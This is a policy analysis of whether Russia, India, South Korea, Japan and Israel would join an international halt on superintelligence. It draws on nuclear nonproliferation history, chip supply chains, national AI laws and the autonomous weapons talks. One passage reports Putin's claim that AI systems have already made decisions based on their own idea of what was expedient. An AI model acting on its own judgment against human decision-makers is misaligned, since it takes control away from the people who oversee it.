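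The United States could take away the technology and the protection that South Korea needed. It had no comparable hold over India, which never joined the NPT. India carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict such sales. But India already had its own scientists, uranium and reactors, and it tested weapons again in 1998. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restrictions. A government planning to defy a halt might therefore expect other countries to forgive it eventually.

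The United States had the most leverage over Israel's nuclear program but eventually decided not to use it. Israel built its reactor at Dimona with French help and stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American presidents pressed for inspections in the 1960s, but in 1969 President Nixon reportedly accepted an undeclared arsenal as long as Israel neither tested a weapon nor announced that it had one. A halt on superintelligence could fail in the same way if the United States quietly exempted an ally.

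A state could join the halt and later leave, as North Korea did with the NPT. UN sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. To prevent a repeat, Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A state that wanted to build superintelligence would have reason to ignore this requirement, but its refusal would at least give the other members early warning.

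AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, some of which favour a coalition. Modern chips are much harder to make than a simple nuclear weapon. India developed its own nuclear industry over several decades, but even China, with far more money and engineers, still cannot match TSMC. Chips also fail within years or decades, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years. A bomb mainly endangers other countries, but a government that understood the case for a halt would know that superintelligence might kill its own people.

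Other differences make a halt harder to enforce than the NPT. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips for ordinary business, but no one ever sold weapons-grade plutonium that way. A thief can copy a model's weights in hours, but cannot copy a stolen bomb. A halt must also meet a much higher standard. The NPT counts as a success although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built weapons. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence outside the agreement as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so a halt with four such failures would have failed completely.

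### If China stayed outside and supplied Russia

Most of these measures become much weaker if China refuses to join. China could supply Russia with both chips and ordinary goods, although Huawei already has more Chinese customers than it can serve. China could also veto Security Council sanctions, as Russia can, and an attack on Chinese engineers or equipment in Russia would risk war with two nuclear powers.

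The coalition could still slow China's own production by withholding Korean memory, Dutch lithography machines and Japanese materials. Japan and South Korea would then matter even more than in a halt that China had joined. Memory may not remain a bottleneck for long, though. Counterpoint Research lists no Chinese company among the makers of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of ordinary memory chips called DRAM. But the Chinese firm CXMT raised its share of the wider DRAM market from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026.

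If China were outside the agreement, Russia would be a secondary problem. China has roughly 150 times as much computing power as the middle estimate for Russia, and would gain little by giving scarce chips to a neighbour that might one day use them against it. China might give Russia chips to get around a rule that applied only on Chinese territory, but outside the agreement it would face no such rule.

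The situation would be harder to deal with if China joined the agreement and secretly supplied Russia with chips. Inspectors in Chinese factories might notice that chips were missing, but the Executive Council could not punish China without China's consent. The United States would have to act alone, and might decide to leave the agreement and resume its own research. A small amount of Chinese help could therefore end the halt well before Russia had trained anything dangerous.

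The United States, China and Russia have at least discussed a similar problem. *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) reports that the three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised dialogue on preventing nuclear proliferation. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Cole that China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations, which it considers unfair to its interests. Under MIRI's plan, China would have to accept limits on its own AI before it could help impose them on Russia.

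## What the five governments say about slowing AI

Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund and an envoy of President Putin, quickly rejected the American AI companies' September 2026 call for a slowdown. "You cannot put the genie back in the bottle," he wrote on X, as Vesti's *Глава РФПИ высказался о возможности замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026) reported on September 13. President Trump was also unreceptive, defending his administration's light regulation of AI and calling the people raising safety concerns "negative forces", according to The Moscow Times' *«Может уничтожить всех людей»* (2026).

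### Russia's response

Dmitriev's job is to attract investment, and a one-line post is not government policy, so Putin's own remarks matter more. He spoke on October 1 at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual meeting of Russian and foreign experts. According to RT (2026), a Russian state broadcaster, he said that history shows technological progress cannot be stopped, but that people must be aware of its risks.

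Putin has acknowledged the dangers of AI. In Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026), he says that AI has already made decisions based on its own idea of what was expedient, in both civilian and military use. He expected algorithms to take on more responsibility. In remarks quoted in Prime's *Искусственный интеллект должен быть инструментом в руках человека* (2026), he said that humans should make the final decisions. RT's *Путин: миру нужно своевременно выработать правила использования ИИ* (2026) reports that he also thought it would be "very good" to agree in time on rules for using AI in the interests of all humanity.

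Rules for using AI would govern what armies and companies do with finished systems, whereas MIRI's training cap would stop developers from building some systems at all. Russia could support such rules and reject the cap without contradicting itself. Putin's claim that progress cannot be stopped is a prediction, not a refusal to join an agreement. A leader who expects his rivals to continue has reason to say this whether or not he would like everyone to stop.

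At Valdai, Putin also asked how a country can protect its security and identity without cutting itself off from world progress or falling behind. In July, his aide Maxim Oreshkin had called for AI to remain available to all countries, according to a Vesti headline. Both men seem worried that other countries will control AI that Russia needs.

The foreign ministry has made the same complaint more sharply. In September Washington told the UN General Assembly that it would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" suggests the technology is not real. In Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), published on October 12, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov calls the change a departure from human control and part of an American strategy of technological dominance. He also complains that the technology is becoming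 concentrated in a few states and corporations, and that sanctions he considers illegitimate are becoming normal.

Alimov objected to a name, not to building machines that outperform people at everything. The new American usage could still complicate a halt, because if "super intelligence" officially means any AI, a treaty banning it would seem to ban chatbots and medical software too. Negotiators would have to define the ban by training compute or tested abilities, as MIRI's draft partly does already.

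Given his complaint, a coalition might present a halt to Moscow as a limit on American dominance, since American companies would have to stop first. But the coalition would enforce the halt mainly through chip controls, which Russia would probably see as more of the sanctions it already condemns.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Putin sounded more hopeful on November 19, 2026, after meeting Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He said the three had discussed AI and that "in general everyone agreed" to pay attention to some of its uses, so that they would not threaten security. In the remark, quoted in RT's *Путин назвал безопасность главным условием развития ИИ* (2026), he mentioned no deadline, further meeting or limit on development.

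The joint declaration by the Chinese, Russian and U.S. heads of state does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text, which has four points. The three countries committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to supply more refined petroleum, agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

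The United States had not released the declaration when AP published *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). AP reports that the meeting lasted a little over an hour, which left little time for AI alongside other topics. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AP that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks on nuclear arsenals.

The summit is therefore weak evidence that the three powers would limit AI, but it does show that their leaders can meet and agree on a short list of common aims. MIRI's plan begins with similarly small steps. The three governments could add a dialogue on AI to the one they have promised on nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi may also have discussed more between themselves. In September Trump said that regulating AI would be one of the main topics of his talks with Xi in the United States, according to a Sputnik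 headline.

India and Japan might resent a halt that the great powers designed without them. Both have campaigned for decades for permanent seats on the UN Security Council. In Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026), Xi refers to the three summit countries as permanent members of the Council and says that major countries "shoulder special responsibilities".

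### India, South Korea, Japan and Israel at summits and the United Nations

In November 2023, India, South Korea, Japan and Israel joined the United States, China and more than 20 others in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety. Britain had not invited Russia. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It set no limits, and its signatories promised only to study the risks and cooperate on policy.

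They went slightly further in May 2024, when South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries, including these four, agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer reduced them. Sixteen companies, among them South Korea's Naver and Samsung, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This promise is the closest any of these summits came to a conditional halt, but it was voluntary, and each company would judge whether it had met its own thresholds.

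Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, described the danger in terms close to MIRI's when he told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that self-taught machines might eventually control humans. He said the leading nations had to address such dangers together and quickly, but he did not propose a limit on building such machines. The head of Israel's AI directorate has since spoken of an arms race.

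South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chaired a debate on AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025. He compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour people, an image he borrowed from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. He called for international cooperation, but in the same period his government was promising hundreds of thousands of chips.

India emphasizes access to AI. At the Paris summit in February 2025, which India co-chaired, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for common standards to address risks and build trust. He also said governance should promote innovation and make AI available to everyone, especially in the Global South. A year later India hosted the next summit and named it after AI's "impact" instead of its safety. Japan officially aims to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

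These statements were all made before the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, so they show general attitudes rather than responses to that call. Governments that sounded relaxed in 2025 might take a halt more seriously because of it.

### Laws on the most powerful models

South Korea has the strictest relevant law of the four. Its AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and the accompanying decree sets extra duties for developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. They must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and report to the science ministry. The threshold is 100 times MIRI's training cap and more than ten times Motif's entire computing allotment in the national contest.

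The planned South Korean frontier project could reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in five to ten weeks, running its 10,000 Vera Rubin chips at 40% utilisation. The developer would then have to manage the model's risks, but the law would not stop the run. Fines under the act are capped at 30 million won (about $22,000), which would hardly matter to a project costing billions of dollars, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year. The act would help a halt mainly by giving South Korean officials an existing legal reason to ask how much compute a developer has used.

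Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 has no fines. It calls on companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and issue guidance. Japanese companies often follow official guidance without a legal penalty, so the act may influence them more than its text suggests. But it would be too weak to enforce a ban against a company or government that wanted to break the ban.

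On March 1, 2024, India's IT ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It withdrew the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups and investors objected. The ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommended relying on existing laws for the time being. Their seven principles include safety, but another is "Innovation over Restraint", and the guidelines are far from supporting a halt.

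In 2023, Israel chose to leave AI to each industry's regulators instead of passing a general law. But in September 2024 it was among the first countries to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that join do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, which makes it easy for Israel to accept. A halt on superintelligence could not include that exemption, because it is meant to prevent holdouts such as secret military projects.

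Russia's new AI law, which requires models to conform to traditional values, mainly regulates what models output and who controls them. None of these national rules sets an upper limit on training.

### What the talks on autonomous weapons show

The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without direct human control, are a harder test for governments than making promises that require nothing of them. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

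Russia used this in November 2026, when it blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference in a dispute over the rights of observers (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Most states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the following days.

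At about 2 a.m. on November 21, the last night, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The plan no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. An hour and a half later, the plan used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Two days earlier, Putin had spoken of a general agreement in Shenzhen to prevent threats from AI.

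Løvold favours a treaty and blames the United States as well as Russia. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) likewise describes both as reluctant. In an earlier round in September, the two had reportedly removed several passages on human control from a draft report. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, defended the cuts in Lenta.ru's *«Контроль невозможен»* (2026). He argued that the two countries were removing value judgements and aligning the text with existing humanitarian law, while others were weakening it with vague ethical principles. He has a point that a treaty needs provisions an army can follow, but that is a reason to write precise prohibitions, and Russia refused to mention any.

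The other countries' views are easiest to compare by their votes on a UN General Assembly resolution in December 2023. In it, the Assembly said there was an urgent need to address the problems raised by autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General for a report. The resolution passed 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. The table shows the five countries' votes alongside the Bletchley Declaration and their domestic rules.

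| Country | Joined the Bletchley Declaration | UN vote on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Main domestic approach to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No, not invited | Against | Security checks and rules on values |
| India | Yes | Against | Existing laws and voluntary guidelines |
| South Korea | Yes | In favour | Risk management from 10²⁶ FLOP, small fines |
| Japan | Yes | In favour | Government guidance without fines |
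| Israel | Yes | Abstained | Separate rules for each industry |

India voted against this resolution seven weeks after signing the Bletchley Declaration, even though the resolution banned nothing. India argued that the subject belonged in the Geneva talks and that a binding treaty would be premature. Israel has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is enough. Both countries face armed enemies and build their own weapons, so they have an interest in avoiding new restrictions on those weapons.

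Treaties on older weapons show a similar division. When the need for consensus at talks in Geneva blocked a ban on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, Canada and other countries negotiated one elsewhere, and a different group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Of the five countries, only Japan joined either treaty, and it joined both. South Korea relies on mines along its border with the North, so its support for a mild resolution in 2023 does not mean it would give up a weapon it thinks it needs.

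Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should now pursue it outside the Geneva convention. That approach worked reasonably well for mines, because a treaty can save lives in the countries that join even if others stay out. A halt on superintelligence could begin the same way, but it would eventually have to include every country able to build the banned system.

The Geneva talks may also make these governments seem more resistant to a halt than they would be. Russia uses drones with growing autonomy in its war against Ukraine, so limits on them would hurt it immediately, but it has no superintelligence to give up and little prospect of building one soon. The clearest lesson of the talks is that if a coalition gives Russia a veto while a halt is still being negotiated, it can expect Russia to use that veto over single words.

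Even if Russia signed a halt, it might not comply. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and it secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for most of the following two decades. A Russian promise not to build superintelligence would be much more credible if other countries could check how many AI chips Russia has.

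### Fable 5 and the fear of losing access

Kan and colleagues report that the United States temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. The ban gave other countries a practical reason to want their own models, because governments worried about dependence could now point to an actual case of Washington withdrawing a leading model.

The ban strengthens the argument for sovereign AI but does not show that every country needs a frontier model. A tax office that lost access to Fable 5 could probably manage with Motif 3 or downloaded Chinese weights. But a cyber defender with an older model could be at a serious disadvantage against an attacker with a newer one.

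A halt would ease that problem, because attackers would stop getting newer models. But the coalition could cut outsiders off from existing models, and a government that had seen the Fable 5 ban would take that threat seriously. It might join to keep its access, or it might just as easily stockpile chips and weights before a halt began.

The ban also shows that the American government can restrain its own companies' strongest products, whatever Trump thinks of people who raise safety concerns. Allies would be more reassured if Washington had to consult them first. As long as it decides alone, they will find it hard to tell whether a measure is meant for safety or for trade.

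### What a state that is behind stands to gain or lose

A country that expects to lose a race has an obvious reason to want the race stopped. A simple comparison shows when that reason is strong enough. A government that cares only about its own country should prefer a halt to a continued race if:

p × C + (1 − p) × D > F

Here p is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and C is what the country would lose if that happened. D is what it would lose if the race ended safely but another country controlled superintelligence. F is what it would lose by staying behind under a halt.

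Suppose a country rates the harm from a catastrophe at 100, from living under a foreign superintelligence at 30, and from staying behind under a halt at 20. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the expected harm from a continued race is 37 (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 30). That is more than 20, so the country should want a halt. A leading country that expects to win might count a safe victory as a gain of 50, and it would lose nothing by being frozen in first place. At the same 10% risk, racing gives it an expected net gain of 35 (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100), so it should keep racing. The numbers are invented, but they show why second-tier AI states could be easier to persuade than the United States.

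A government should prefer the race if it thinks catastrophe is impossible and expects the winner to share its technology on fair terms, because D is then only 10 and the left side falls below F. India's official optimism about the spread of AI fits this view. Putin's remarks fit it less well, because he expects foreign AI to bring foreign control. On his own argument, a race that Russia is losing should worry him more than a halt.

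How much a government would mind staying behind depends on how fair the halt looks. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to build any. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this "nuclear apartheid". MIRI's cap would invite the same objection. Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model might need five times as much compute as the cap allows, while American companies could keep using models trained with hundreds of times as much. A coalition could make staying behind easier to accept by guaranteeing Indian hospitals and companies access to those models, but Indian officials would know that this access could be withdrawn.

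Israel might lose less from a halt than its leaders' talk of an arms race suggests. Israel depends on having better military technology than its larger enemies, and much of that advantage comes from narrow systems such as missile defence, which it could keep improving under a halt. A rival with superintelligence would be far more dangerous to Israel than one with AI no better than its own. Japan and South Korea could also live with a cap on AI capabilities if it suited their industries.

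A government that wants others to stop may not agree to stop itself. Each of the five might think it would do best if everyone else joined a halt and it stayed free to continue. The temptation is weakest for a country that could make little progress alone and would lose its chip supply by trying, and strongest for one that already has the chips. Governments that distrust a future halt therefore have a reason to buy chips now.
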